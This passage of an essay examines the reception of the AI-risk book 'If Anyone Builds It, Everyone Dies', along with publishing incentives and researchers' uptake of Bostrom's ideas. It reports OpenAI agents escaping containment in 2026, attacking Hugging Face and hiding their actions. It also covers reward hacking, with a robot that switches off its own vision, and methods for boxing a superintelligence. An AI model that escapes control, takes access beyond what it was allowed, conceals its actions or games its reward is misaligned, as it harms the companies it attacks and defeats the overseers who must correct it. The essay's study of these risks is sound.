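| Clara Collier | Asterisk | Shares the worry, rejects the argument | More accessible than the authors' older work, but less coherent | No, read their old blog posts |
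| Shakeel Hashim | Transformer | Accepts the warning, finds steps missing | Smug and painful to read | No, "such a chore to read" |
| Kelsey Piper | The Argument | Agrees with about half and finds the rest unproven | Needed a better editor | To people who doubt a superintelligence could kill us |
| Scott Alexander | His blog | Much less certain than the authors | Suits general readers | Yes |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | His newsletter | Probably true | Liked it, but thinks it isn't for everyone | Yes |
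| Will MacAskill | Online "Mini-review" | Rejects the arguments, especially those from evolution | Praises the plain speaking, dislikes the parables | No |
| A safety researcher | Online post | Not persuaded | First two parts are the best explanation for a general audience | Yes, except the third part |

Whether reviewers feared superintelligence did not predict their verdict on IABIED. The seven reviewers other than the two newspapers all take the danger seriously, but three recommend the book, three don't, and Piper recommends it to some people. Sceptics were also divided. The columnist Matthew Yglesias, who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon and says he is not a "doomer", recommended it. Timothy Lee rejects its central arguments but thought it surprisingly well written. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims for AI, called it deeply flawed but said that much of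 it was worth heeding. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found the arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed, and the economist Robin Hanson thought they proved far too much.

The reviewers' verdicts are better explained by what they thought a popular book was for. Collier admits that she cares more about whether the book's arguments are sound than about whether it raises awareness. She objects to the idea that anything that draws attention to AI risk must be good, because the details of the argument determine which research and which laws make sense. The safety researcher rejected the book's conclusion but recommended it because it explains the basic problem to people who have never heard of it.

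Hardly any of the worried reviewers objected to the bluntness itself. Mowshowitz reports that even MacAskill praised the authors for plainly saying what they believe, and Yglesias gave them credit for not avoiding an unfashionable conclusion. Most complaints were about certainty, missing steps and prose. Hashim connects these faults to credibility most directly. He writes that the style does "not project competence", which matters more when the authors are asking governments to threaten to bomb data centres. John Pressman, another critic, said a real emergency does not begin with "Once Upon a Time", referring to the parables that open the chapters.

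The clearest exception is Zack Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. He accused the authors of treating doom as inevitable and argued that people should accept uncertainty and allow for the benefits of AI. Mowshowitz thought this misdescribed the book, because its prediction applies only if someone builds the machine. Robinson is also a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, one of the companies whose work the authors want to stop. Mowshowitz lowered his opinion of both organizations.

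Some readers treated IABIED as the AI safety field's official case. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wanted to answer critics who had told them their work would destroy the world. They found "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", so they chose IABIED as the closest thing to one and replied to it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Safety researchers who disagree with Yudkowsky about most things may therefore still have to answer for his arguments. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes a sympathetic reader's disappointment. Its writer knew that many respected AI researchers had signed a 2023 statement about extinction, and he expected the founder of the field to explain clearly why they were so concerned, but he did not think the book did so.

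### Whether people get only one try

Collier's most serious objection is that the authors barely defend their claim that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". In their earlier work, this claim rested on an intelligence explosion that would be over before anyone could react. Collier found two sentences about the explosion in the introduction and no defence of it. If AI improves gradually instead, people can learn from the failures of each generation, and a disaster is no longer nearly certain.

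Yudkowsky told her that his argument does not need a fast intelligence explosion, and Mowshowitz agrees. There has to be a first AI capable of defeating humanity, however slowly it arrives. Everything people know about controlling AI at that moment will come from systems that could not have defeated them. In this sense, people have only one chance to get this right, even if progress is perfectly smooth.

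But whether the first attempt is likely to fail depends on how different the first dangerous system is from the one before it. If it is only slightly more capable, methods that worked last month will probably still work. The authors compare relying on them to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus replies that they never explain why the difference should be so large. Perhaps they assume that machine intelligence will leap ahead at some threshold, as human intelligence did once human brains had grown several times larger than those of chimpanzees. If so, Collier is right that the argument depends heavily on a jump. A system's behavior could also change suddenly without a sudden increase in ability, because the system can tell that it is now able to win. The authors needed to argue this at length for readers who had not followed years of discussion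 on LessWrong.

Collier also noticed that Yudkowsky kept his conclusion after its original premises no longer held. In 2006 he expected programmers to write an AI by hand, and he thought it would end up with alien values. Engineers now grow AIs by training them on human writing, and he cites the fact that they are grown as evidence for the same conclusion. This should bother a reader, but it doesn't refute the conclusion, because a conclusion can be true for more than one reason.

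She also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week and that openly hostile behaviour was very rare. Others complained instead that the authors had left out much of their best evidence. Hashim wanted the book to include more of the growing experimental research in which AI systems did the things it warns about.

Aella, a writer who does not claim to be neutral and whom Mowshowitz calls biased, lost patience with the dispute. She imagined a man who writes a book warning the public about an asteroid, only for his fellow scientists to complain that he ignored their objection that it is 20% slower. The analogy works against reviewers who agree that extinction is likely. It works less well against Collier, MacAskill and Kraus, who disputed whether AI is on course to cause extinction, because that cannot be calculated the way astronomers calculate an asteroid's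 path.

### Two complaints about fairness

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the New York Times of a simple factual error. Adler says Marche wrote that the book "fails to define the terms of its discussion" and defines neither intelligence nor superintelligence. Adler found a definition of superintelligence on page 4 and one of intelligence on page 20. The passages that Kraus quotes support him, since they describe a superintelligence as a mind that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task". If Marche wrote what Adler says he did, the Times was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares were also careful enough about definitions to avoid the term "artificial general intelligence", because people disagree so much about what it means.

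Marche could have made the better complaint that the authors' definition is ambiguous. They also describe a superintelligence as "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a much higher standard. A machine could outdo every individual scientist and still be no match for all of them working together with their laboratories and several centuries of written knowledge. The difference matters to the authors' claim that people would certainly lose. Marche instead told Times readers, wrongly, that the authors hadn't bothered to define their subject.

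The other complaint concerns Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster. Around 1999, when he was about 20, he expected nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity. It did not arrive, and his critics see the same pattern in IABIED, where a technology again arrives suddenly and kills everyone. Sable also invents microscopic factories that rearrange atoms, which Collier mocks as a "Yudkowsky classic".

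Yudkowsky's defenders can say that nobody should judge a man in his forties by what he predicted at 20. He has also changed his mind about larger questions. In 2000 he founded the organization that became MIRI to build a superintelligence, but he reversed course when he decided it would be dangerous.

Yudkowsky's later forecasts about AI are more relevant, and their record is mixed. For years he doubted that neural networks would amount to much, and he has admitted that this was a mistake. He also predicted that AI would go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time. Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher who defended the book against Collier, called that view understandable at the time but "quite wrong". The error matters because AIs of intermediate intelligence might help people solve the safety problem. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky was still more right than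 wrong, because AI will probably cross that range in years rather than decades, and most people don't realize how soon it could pass Einstein.

A failed forecast counts against taking Yudkowsky's word for something, but not against an argument that readers can check. Richard Korzekwa, who helped with the book's launch, says the authors "don't expect you to believe them on authority". That is a good defence for people who read the book, but David Karsten, who also recommends it, reminds his readers that most of their conversations about it will be with people who haven't. Those people hear that two experts are certain everyone will die. They can assess only the experts, so it is fair for them to ask about the failed 2010 forecast.

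### Why buyers liked it more than critics did

In the first days after publication, according to Mowshowitz, IABIED averaged 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on the book review site Goodreads. An average of 4.8 is close to unanimous. If every rating were either one star or five, 95% would be five. The critics in the table were much less enthusiastic.

The difference is little evidence of which group judged the book better, because the two groups came to it in different ways. An editor can assign a book to a critic who expects to hate it, and the critic has to finish it to get paid. Customers choose what they read, and hardly anyone pays $30 for a book with this title if they think the idea is ridiculous. Launch-week buyers were especially likely to have followed Yudkowsky for years or to have heard about the book from friends in AI safety. Only some of them left a rating, and people with strong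 feelings are more likely to do so. Launch ratings miss readers like Williams, who had not planned to read the book and reviewed it 14 months later.

The gap between the two sites may not mean much either. Goodreads labels three stars "liked it" and four "really liked it", so a satisfied reader can reasonably give a lower score there than on Amazon. Even a five-star rating does not show that the reader accepts the book's thesis. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave it five stars on Goodreads while noting significant holes in its central argument. His main fear is that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be disastrous because of what people would do with it.

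The ratings show that the book satisfied the people it first reached. This is significant because that audience included some of its harshest critics. The ratings do not show what undecided people would think after reading the book, or whether the title kept them from picking it up.

In an appeal for donations that December, MIRI (2025) called the launch "a success" and cited the bestseller list, places on lists of the year's best books, and praise from an unusual mixture of celebrities. An organization is unlikely to announce a failure when it is asking for donations. The evidence MIRI cited shows that the book got attention, but not whether researchers and officials came to think less of the field, as the incrementalists had feared.

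### After one year

On 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares marked the book's anniversary with a post, *One Year Closer*, written with Duncan Sabien, and gave away a thousand electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Before discussing how the book had aged, they listed what had happened since publication. AI agents had learned to do programming jobs that take people hours. Anthropic had found that one of its models could break into computers about as well as a government's hackers. In May, agents inside OpenAI had begun escaping the systems meant to contain them, and by July they were attacking other companies. The post complains that OpenAI did not begin to explain this until the end of July, and that the public learned in August that the incident was worse than the first announcements had suggested.

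The largest attack was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, about 700 OpenAI agents took part, and many tried to hide what they had done. Soares took some hope from this because the public could watch part of what he had warned about happen, and because nobody has found permanent damage so far.

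The incident fits the first part of IABIED. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into another company, and the agents sought resources and internet access because these helped with their tasks. It also makes one of Kraus's objections look weaker. In 2025 he found it implausible that a company would release something like Sable without serious testing, or that an AI's attacks would go unrecognized, but OpenAI's agents were loose for weeks before the public knew.

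But investigators identified the culprits, which never happens in Sable's story, and people could take back anything the agents took over. Collier had argued that people would get more than one chance to learn from dangerous behaviour, and the events of summer 2026 were one such chance. The authors can answer that these agents were not superintelligent and that the first superintelligent ones will not leave time for an investigation. The year's events therefore supported the claim that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not choose, but did not settle whether people will be able to recover from the first serious failure.

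Some journalists now treated the book's thesis as one side of a live debate. On 15 September the news site Zeteo published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) and promised a reply the next day from the technology critic Paris Marx. Its editor asked readers whether they should be worried or whether the warnings were overblown. This was better treatment than being compared to Scientology, but an editor who wants a lively argument has reason to invite the bluntest speaker on each side.

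The invitation also came just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Gioino reports that Soares has had a wider audience since then. Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two before resigning, and Soares suggested that he consider organizing his colleagues instead of quitting. "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice," Soares said. Coxon's statement was about as blunt as the book's title and seems to have spread further in a week than the book's argument had in a year. This supports MIRI's view that plain warnings can get a hearing, but Coxon had just given up a job at one of the companies he was warning about, which Yudkowsky and Soares could not do.

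Soares has not become more cautious. In an October 2026 podcast he compared his confidence to that of someone watching an ordinary player face the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The spectator is sure who will win but not which piece will give checkmate. Soares now thinks an escaped AI would move faster than Sable does, and could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they were close to producing a superintelligence. He also gave a date, which the book avoids doing. Asked whether there was more than a 50% chance that people won't be around in ten years, he said that was how it looked to him. If people are still around in October 2036, his critics will be able to quote this alongside Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast, although an event with a 55% chance of happening fails to happen almost half the time.

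## Whether publishing and authors' interests distort the case

Gioino reports that Soares hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years because he expects AI to kill everyone. This is good evidence that he believes his forecast, since he will have less to live on if he is wrong, but it is no evidence that the forecast is correct. Many people who distrust the popular AI books don't think the authors are lying, but suspect that publishers choose the most frightening version of a case and that authors come to believe whatever pays their salaries.

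### How a trade book gets made

An antitrust trial produced one of the best descriptions of the book business. In October 2022, after publishers, agents and authors had testified, a federal judge stopped Penguin Random House, the largest American publisher, from buying a rival. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022), an agent sends editors a manuscript or sometimes only a proposal. An interested editor estimates the book's sales from those of similar books to decide how much to offer. The highest bidder usually wins. A publisher may therefore commit to a book's conclusion before the author has written out the argument.

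Only 35 books in 100 make a profit, and the top 4% of those, one or two books, bring in 60% of the total profit. Publishers accept many failures to get a rare hit. A manuscript that predicts everyone's death probably looks like a better bet to them than one that puts the risk at 5% and spends a chapter on definitions, even if the second is better argued. According to Authors Alliance's *Opinion Released in U.S. v. Bertelsmann* (2022), the judge was describing books that publishers expect to sell well, and many authors struggle to find a publisher. But most of the books warning about AI came from the five big publishing groups, so the judge's description fits them fairly well.

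The publisher pays the author an advance against future royalties, and the author keeps the advance even if the book sells poorly. Hardcover royalties are usually 10% for the first 5,000 copies, 12.5% for the next 5,000 and 15% after that. If those rates apply to a $30 cover price, 100,000 hardcovers would earn about $439,000 in royalties, and the publisher would first subtract the advance. The head of Hachette, which owns the American publisher of IABIED, said that about half of its books earn back their advances, but the government's economist found that fewer than 15% of contracts for expected top sellers do. An author with such a contract therefore usually earns no extra money from selling another copy, though it may still bring influence, speaking invitations and a larger advance next time.

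Nobody has to check a book's argument before it is published. In The Bookseller's *Carelessness rife in UK publishing fact checking as concerns grow over workloads*, an editor with nearly a decade in one team guessed that they had personally fact-checked ten books at most. Another had queried a disproven theory about how the Moon formed, but the author wanted to keep it, and the book later won an award. The literary agent Chris Parris-Lamb told Columbia Journalism Review that many books reach the shops unchecked. Editors also said they were expected to trust esteemed academics and respected journalists, so the credentials that reassure readers can make a publisher less careful.

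University presses do more vetting. Manchester University Press sends even its trade books to outside experts twice, once as a proposal and once as a manuscript. These reviewers can catch a misread study but can't certify a forecast about a machine that doesn't exist. *Superintelligence*, the book Goertzel complained about, came from Oxford University Press.

### The campaign for IABIED

Four months before publication, Soares used the LessWrong post *Eliezer and I wrote a book* to ask readers to preorder. His publisher had told him that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of making the bestseller list and that 20,000 would be "a big deal". Preorders count towards first-week sales, and a large number of them also encourages the publisher to print more copies and shops to display them. MIRI offered two online events to people who preordered, one with Tim Urban, who had already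 endorsed the book. It also ran a competition to design the book's advertisements.

One LessWrong reader ordered ten copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because it seemed the most cost-effective way to help they had seen in a long time. Another reader pointed out Soares's warning that bulk orders didn't count and could hurt, and the first reader decided to cancel. On publication day, MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* suggested buying copies as Christmas gifts and asked people to review the book on Amazon and Goodreads. Some of the high ratings in launch week may therefore have come from people responding to this request.

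All this is normal for a big launch, and it worked. A forum post, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, lists the book as seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction. It was 13th in hardcover nonfiction on a Publishers Weekly list from that autumn that WTOP reprinted.

The bestseller lists differ partly because their compilers use different methods. Horowitz-Ghazi (2026) explains in *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* that the New York Times surveys bookshops each week but keeps their names secret. Since 1995 it has printed a dagger beside books that it thinks reached the list through bulk sales. In *Did Ari Emanuel Buy His Way Onto the 'NYT' Bestseller List?*, Lewis (2026) describes a book that reached second place on the Times list but was left off the Publishers Weekly list because BookScan had flagged too many bulk sales.

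Soares's supporters mostly seem to have bought one copy or a few, which is very different from hiring a firm to buy thousands. But buying a book to push it up a bestseller list doesn't show that the public wants to read it. If 10,000 sales are enough to make the list, a well-organized community can supply a good part of them. Being on the list then attracts buyers from outside the community, because bestseller lists have a "rich-gets-richer effect", as the publishing historian Laura McGrath told Horowitz-Ghazi.

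### What the blurbs are worth

Soares also asked whether any of his readers had "famous friends" who might provide a blurb, a short endorsement printed on a book. In *Why Simon & Schuster’s Flagship Imprint Won’t Require Blurbs Anymore*, Manning, the imprint's publisher, calls blurbs favour trading that "often rewards connections over talent". He stopped requiring them in 2025, after noticing that *Catch-22* and *All the President's Men* had first appeared without any.

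IABIED's list of endorsers was unusually strong. It included the Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had set up the Pentagon's AI centre. Two former White House officials, Jon Wolfsthal and Fiona Hill, also endorsed it. Several of these endorsers had no obvious reason to do MIRI a favour, and the book's title could have embarrassed them. Their support is evidence that the authors' standing had risen among people outside the field.

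The endorsements are weak evidence that the book is right. Bernanke has no special knowledge of AI. Yoshua Bengio is an expert, but he called the book a "thought-provoking scenario" that helps to bring out critical risks and questions, which he could have written without accepting its conclusion. Schneier endorsed it even though he had written in 2023 that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. A reader would also need to know how many people received the book and declined to endorse it. Fifteen endorsements from 20 people would be remarkable, but fifteen from 300 would mostly show that MIRI had asked a lot of people.

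### Where the money went

In *can someone please explain to me why*, a LessWrong reader asked why anyone sincere about extinction would charge for the argument, and said a stranger would dismiss it as a "doomsday grift". One commenter pointed out that the authors had been giving their arguments away online for years and wanted a professionally published book to reach people who don't read long blog posts. The trial evidence supports this, since big publishers can get authors onto television and get senior reviewers to read their books closely. Another commenter answered that *AI 2027*, a free online scenario, had received more attention than almost anything on the bestseller list.

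The accounts don't suggest greed. In *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?*, Soares and Yudkowsky say they spent the whole advance on publicity and that royalties go to MIRI to repay its staff time. They would share in any profit after that, but they don't expect to ever "see a dime" unless the book does dramatically better than they predict. In its December appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) said the costs of producing and promoting the book had "far exceeded any income".

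Royalties would have mattered little to MIRI, which expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. The $439,000 from 100,000 hardcovers would have covered about three weeks. Donations matter far more. The appeal, MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, asked for $6 million and presented the book as the main product of the year's work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match the first $1.6 million. Much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who had also written a blurb for the book. MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million, more than the roughly $8 million it had budgeted for 2026, but it wanted two years' spending in reserve.

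Soares and Yudkowsky draw their salaries from MIRI and acknowledge that the book might bring in donations. This funding is their main financial interest. It depends on donors continuing to believe that the danger is extreme and that MIRI is helping, not on book sales. If they decided that the risk was 5%, they would have to tell the donors who fund their salaries.

Some potential donors wanted evidence beyond the book's reception. A commenter on an effective altruism forum where the appeal was also posted asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. An employee, speaking personally, answered that the book "feels like a slam dunk" and that a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had led to essentially nothing. The employee deserves credit for being candid about the research. But the employee's view of the book was more confident than the appeal itself, in which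 MIRI wrote that it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence and that it still needed to hire someone to measure which of its messages worked.

### What other authors stand to gain

| Author | Interest | Claim to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Donations to MIRI | That the danger is close to certain |
| Bostrom and Russell | Influence, and grants for their field | That more research of their kind is the answer |
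| Suleyman | The success of Microsoft's AI business | That the technology can be contained while companies keep building it |
| Roose | Readers, and access to the companies he covers | That the people he interviewed decided what happened |
| Bender and Hanna | Reputations as critics of AI hype | That the next impressive claim is hype too |
| Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu | The success of their AI start-up | That the case for doom is empty |

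The academics have an interest in being influential. Oxford's case study shows that the university had reason to exaggerate the effects of *Superintelligence*, and Bostrom and Russell both ran research centres that depended on people taking the risk seriously. They could also lose standing among colleagues who thought the subject was silly, a risk that a writer with no academic post would not face.

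Suleyman runs an AI business, yet his publisher sells his book *The Coming Wave* as "an urgent warning". A tobacco executive who says that cigarettes kill is more believable than one who denies it, because he is speaking against his interest. Suleyman's warning is harder to interpret because, as critics of AI hype say, a warning about powerful AI may also advertise it. His reassurances deserve more suspicion than his warning, because his business needs people to believe that someone can build this technology safely.

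A journalist needs a story with characters and a plot. An account of AI as a struggle between a few founders is easier to sell than one about cheaper chips and larger data sets, even if the chips explain more. Journalists can also misread research. An editor told The Bookseller about successful books in which journalists had interpreted studies in ways that "may not have been mathematically correct".

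Sceptics have interests too. Someone who has built a reputation on exposing hype would be embarrassed to say that a hyped system works. Barnett and colleagues published their attack on IABIED on the website of Mechanize, their company, which aims to automate work. The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want would seriously threaten Mechanize's business.

### When an interest is a reason for doubt

Soares and Yudkowsky reply that even the most biased person in the world can say it is raining when it is. They are right, but bias still weakens testimony. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. An impartial expert would assert it 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so that expert's assertion should raise the reader's estimate to about 47%. An expert who makes a living from the claim might assert it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were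 false, which should raise the estimate only to about 11%. The expert's interest makes the testimony nearly worthless, but it gives the reader no reason to go below 10%. Critics who point to MIRI's donors and conclude that AI is safe are wrongly treating that interest as evidence against the claim.

An author's interests are a reason to discount a claim only when readers have to take the author's word for it. If the author gives reasons that readers can check, such as a published experiment or a step in an argument, those reasons are as good or bad as they would be from anyone else. Readers have to take Yudkowsky's word for his 99.5% figure because no published calculation produces it. The same is true of MIRI's report that its conversations with policymakers have become more productive, since no third party was present, and MIRI was asking for money at the time.

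Soares and Yudkowsky go too far in suggesting that examining people's incentives is a poor substitute for evaluating their arguments. Most readers can't evaluate a technical argument about how training shapes an AI's goals. They have to decide whom to trust, and they can reasonably ask who pays the people making the argument.

Publishing also distorts the picture, even when everyone is honest. A publisher choosing among ten equally qualified researchers, whose estimates of the risk run from 1% to 95%, might offer contracts to the two at the extremes because their views make the best book proposals. Both books might be honest and correct in every fact, yet a customer who read both would think that experts are either terrified or contemptuous. The remedy is to survey all ten researchers rather than doubt the two authors' facts.

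Money can also influence which facts people present. MIRI's list of endorsements is accurate but leaves out people who disliked the manuscript. A sceptic's list of failed predictions can be just as accurate and still omit the predictions that came true.

### Whether frightening titles sell

The evidence on titles is poor. Under Soares's post, one commenter guessed that almost everyone would "bounce off" IABIED's title and preferred "If anyone builds it, we lose control". Another said a provocative title on a subject he knew nothing about might once have made him buy a book. Both were regulars on a forum where Yudkowsky is famous, so neither is much like a casual book buyer.

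IABIED's sales show that a book with a frightening title can be a bestseller, but books can sell well without one. *The Coming Wave* was also a New York Times bestseller, and *Superintelligence* sold very well with a title that could belong to a textbook. Nobody knows how IABIED would have sold under a milder title.

The American edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is subtitled "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", while the British edition has the milder subtitle "The Case Against Superintelligent AI". Comparing their sales would reveal little about the effect of the subtitles, because the editions also had different covers and publishers and were sold in countries of very different size. Co-author Nate Soares said that many people have a say in such choices and that authors rarely have the final word on the artwork. Several of his readers disliked the American cover, and one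 thought at first that the book was self-published.

Sales figures can't show whether frightening titles reduce trust. Researchers could test this by giving two randomly chosen groups the same chapter under different titles and asking how competent the authors seem. Publishers already run similar comparisons to see what attracts readers. The journalist Charles Duhigg testified that Random House made 13 or 15 versions of one of his jackets to find out which would get people to pick the book up. It would cost little to ask the same people whether they trusted the author, but publishers have less reason to find that out.

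## Whether AI researchers took up the books' ideas

There is better evidence of what AI researchers thought of the books than of what most readers thought, because researchers write papers that cite the books or avoid citing them, and thousands have answered surveys about the dangers of AI since 2016. The evidence suggests that many researchers now work on problems the books describe, but they often came to those problems in other ways and avoided the books' vocabulary for years.

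### What a citation shows

Scholars have cited *Superintelligence* thousands of times, but sometimes only because papers on the subject usually do. The total is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers took up the book's ideas.

In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) advise university teachers on how to bring ethics into AI classes. They call Bostrom's book "highly influential" and credit it with attracting attention, noting that famous people, including Musk and Gates, expressed concern after it came out. But they say the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would rapidly advance beyond human control, is "likely to be a low-probability problem" compared with others such as killer robots and lost jobs, though they grant that its stakes are extremely high.

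Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made much more use of Bostrom in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They reproduced his list of ways to control a superintelligence, such as sealing it in a box, running it on poor hardware, or setting tripwires that shut it down. Then they asked whether even a perfect set of controls could guarantee that the machine never harms anyone.

Their proof that it could not relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing made famous. No program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people, someone could give it a program that runs any second program in isolation and harms people only if the second one stops. By judging whether the combined program was harmful, the checker would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

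The proof rules out a checker that works on every possible program, but it doesn't rule out proving that one particular machine is safe if it was designed to be easy to check. Engineers already prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way, but this is a judgement about engineering and not part of the theorem.

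Works citing *Superintelligence* also include Brundage's mostly favourable review and a critical article by the philosopher John Danaher, whose abstract appears on PhilArchive. Danaher compares Bostrom to "sceptical theists", who say that suffering is no evidence against God because people can't expect to understand God's reasons. Bostrom similarly warns that good behaviour may be no evidence that an AI is safe, since a clever machine could be pretending. The comparison is unflattering because critics of sceptical theism say it makes ordinary reasoning from evidence impossible. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) mentions the book in half a sentence of history, as a popular work that brought the field's ideas to a broader audience.

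| Citing work | Field | What it does with *Superintelligence* | What the citation is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Futures studies | Accepts most of the argument | Belief |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Computer science | Builds a theorem on its account of control | Respect for the problem |
| Danaher | Philosophy | Criticizes its style of argument | Attention |
| Burton and colleagues | AI teaching | Calls it influential but thinks the danger unlikely | Attention |
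| Jehn and colleagues | Research on global risks | Names it in a short history | Attention |

These are hand-picked examples, so they can't show what share of all citations is friendly.

Jehn and colleagues collected 3,437 documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and grouped them by the references they share. After they removed irrelevant clusters, ten remained, covering subjects from AI and pandemics to food security. The number of documents a year grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the largest subject, followed closely by climate change. Academics now study these ideas, but many of the people writing about them are philosophers, economists or climate modellers who do not build AI.

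A philosopher's book starts at a disadvantage among people who build AI. In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) traced references back to 1950 and found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, whereas modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. A machine learning researcher who enjoyed *Superintelligence* might not think to cite it.

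Citation counts for *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* probably miss even more influence, because both books explain research that a reader can cite directly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field's papers, cites two technical papers that Russell co-wrote about machines that work out what people want. Such citations don't show whether the person citing the paper first met the idea there, in Russell's book or in a lecture. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead of citations because they considered citations too noisy a sign of how researchers receive an idea.

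### From paperclips to a cleaning robot

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and say that one paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), turned the philosophers' worries into a technical programme. In it, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out five problems that people could start experimenting on immediately.

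"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites *Superintelligence* at least three times, but it disagrees with the focus on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, in public discussion of "accidents", its term for harmful behaviour that nobody intended. The paper says that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them can lead to speculation that lacks precision, citing two critics of the book, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence. Towards the end, it places Bostrom and Yudkowsky in a "Futurist Community", separate from machine learning.

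Where Bostrom has a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, Amodei and colleagues have a robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects.** The robot earns its reward for moving a box, so it knocks over a vase that is in the way.
- **Reward hacking.** It earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw out sweet wrappers but not somebody's phone, and it can't keep asking people what belongs to them.
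- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean on a factory floor, and what it learned there may be dangerous in an office.

Readers of Bostrom will recognize the robot that does exactly what its makers rewarded and not what they wanted, and Amodei made the connection himself. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, he said that the same problems in an AI more powerful than humans would lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom describes. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them "quite thought provoking", but he wanted to study the kinds of system people had already built, because he could test an idea on them, find out which part was wrong and try again. His co-author Chris Olah was blunter in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety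 Discussion* (2016), the Google research blog post that announced the paper, where he called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

The paper's references help show where the five problems came from. Machine learning researchers had already written a lot about safe exploration and distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues found less previous work on side effects and reward hacking, the two problems closest to the books. For side effects they credit an informal 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute. It appeared two years before *Superintelligence*, so they got this idea from Bostrom's circle but not from his book. They also cite a 1994 paper in which Oren Etzioni, later one of Bostrom's best-known critics, and a co-author asked AI researchers to find ways to stop software from harming people.

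The paper also drew on the safety movement's money and advice. One of Musk's grants paid for part of Paul Christiano's work on it, and the acknowledgements thank Holden Karnofsky. *Superintelligence* had helped to persuade Karnofsky that the subject deserved funding, so the book may have contributed indirectly to the paper, even though the researchers preferred not to argue in its terms.

Amodei said AI researchers liked the paper much more than he had expected. He was describing the reception of his own work, but Etzioni did tell a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought sceptics such as Etzioni had mostly objected to vagueness, because nobody had told them how to work on the problem. He thought a researcher could now write a paper about it.

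Only a few months earlier, Etzioni had got laughs in Phoenix by saying that Bostrom's talk contained no data. The paper's warmer welcome suggests that many researchers objected more to the way Bostrom presented the problem than to the problem itself. Conn noticed something similar that summer at four White House symposia on AI. Speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, but brought up control and transparency when they described their research. But the paper differed from Bostrom's talk in several ways, any of which could explain the warmer welcome. Machine learning researchers wrote it, several of them at famous companies, and they proposed experiments and did not ask anyone to believe in superintelligence.

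### Where the vocabulary went

Avoiding the books' language became normal. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that existential risk from AI was "not a topic explicitly discussed at length" in any technical research agenda they knew of. They compared their report with five earlier agendas, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and two from MIRI. Even MIRI, the organization most willing to discuss extinction, chose a title for its second agenda that would look more ordinary to a machine learning researcher. Its 2014 agenda was called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, while its 2016 agenda was about "advanced machine learning systems".

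Critch and Krueger suggest several reasons for the silence. Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their work might do. Most research that might help prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, and researchers find it easier to explain their work in terms of those. People had also first heard of the danger from science fiction, and recent news reports relied heavily on those stories, which put off some academics. This last reason supports the view that sensational treatment of AI risk hurt the field, but Critch and Krueger blame fiction and the media, not the books.

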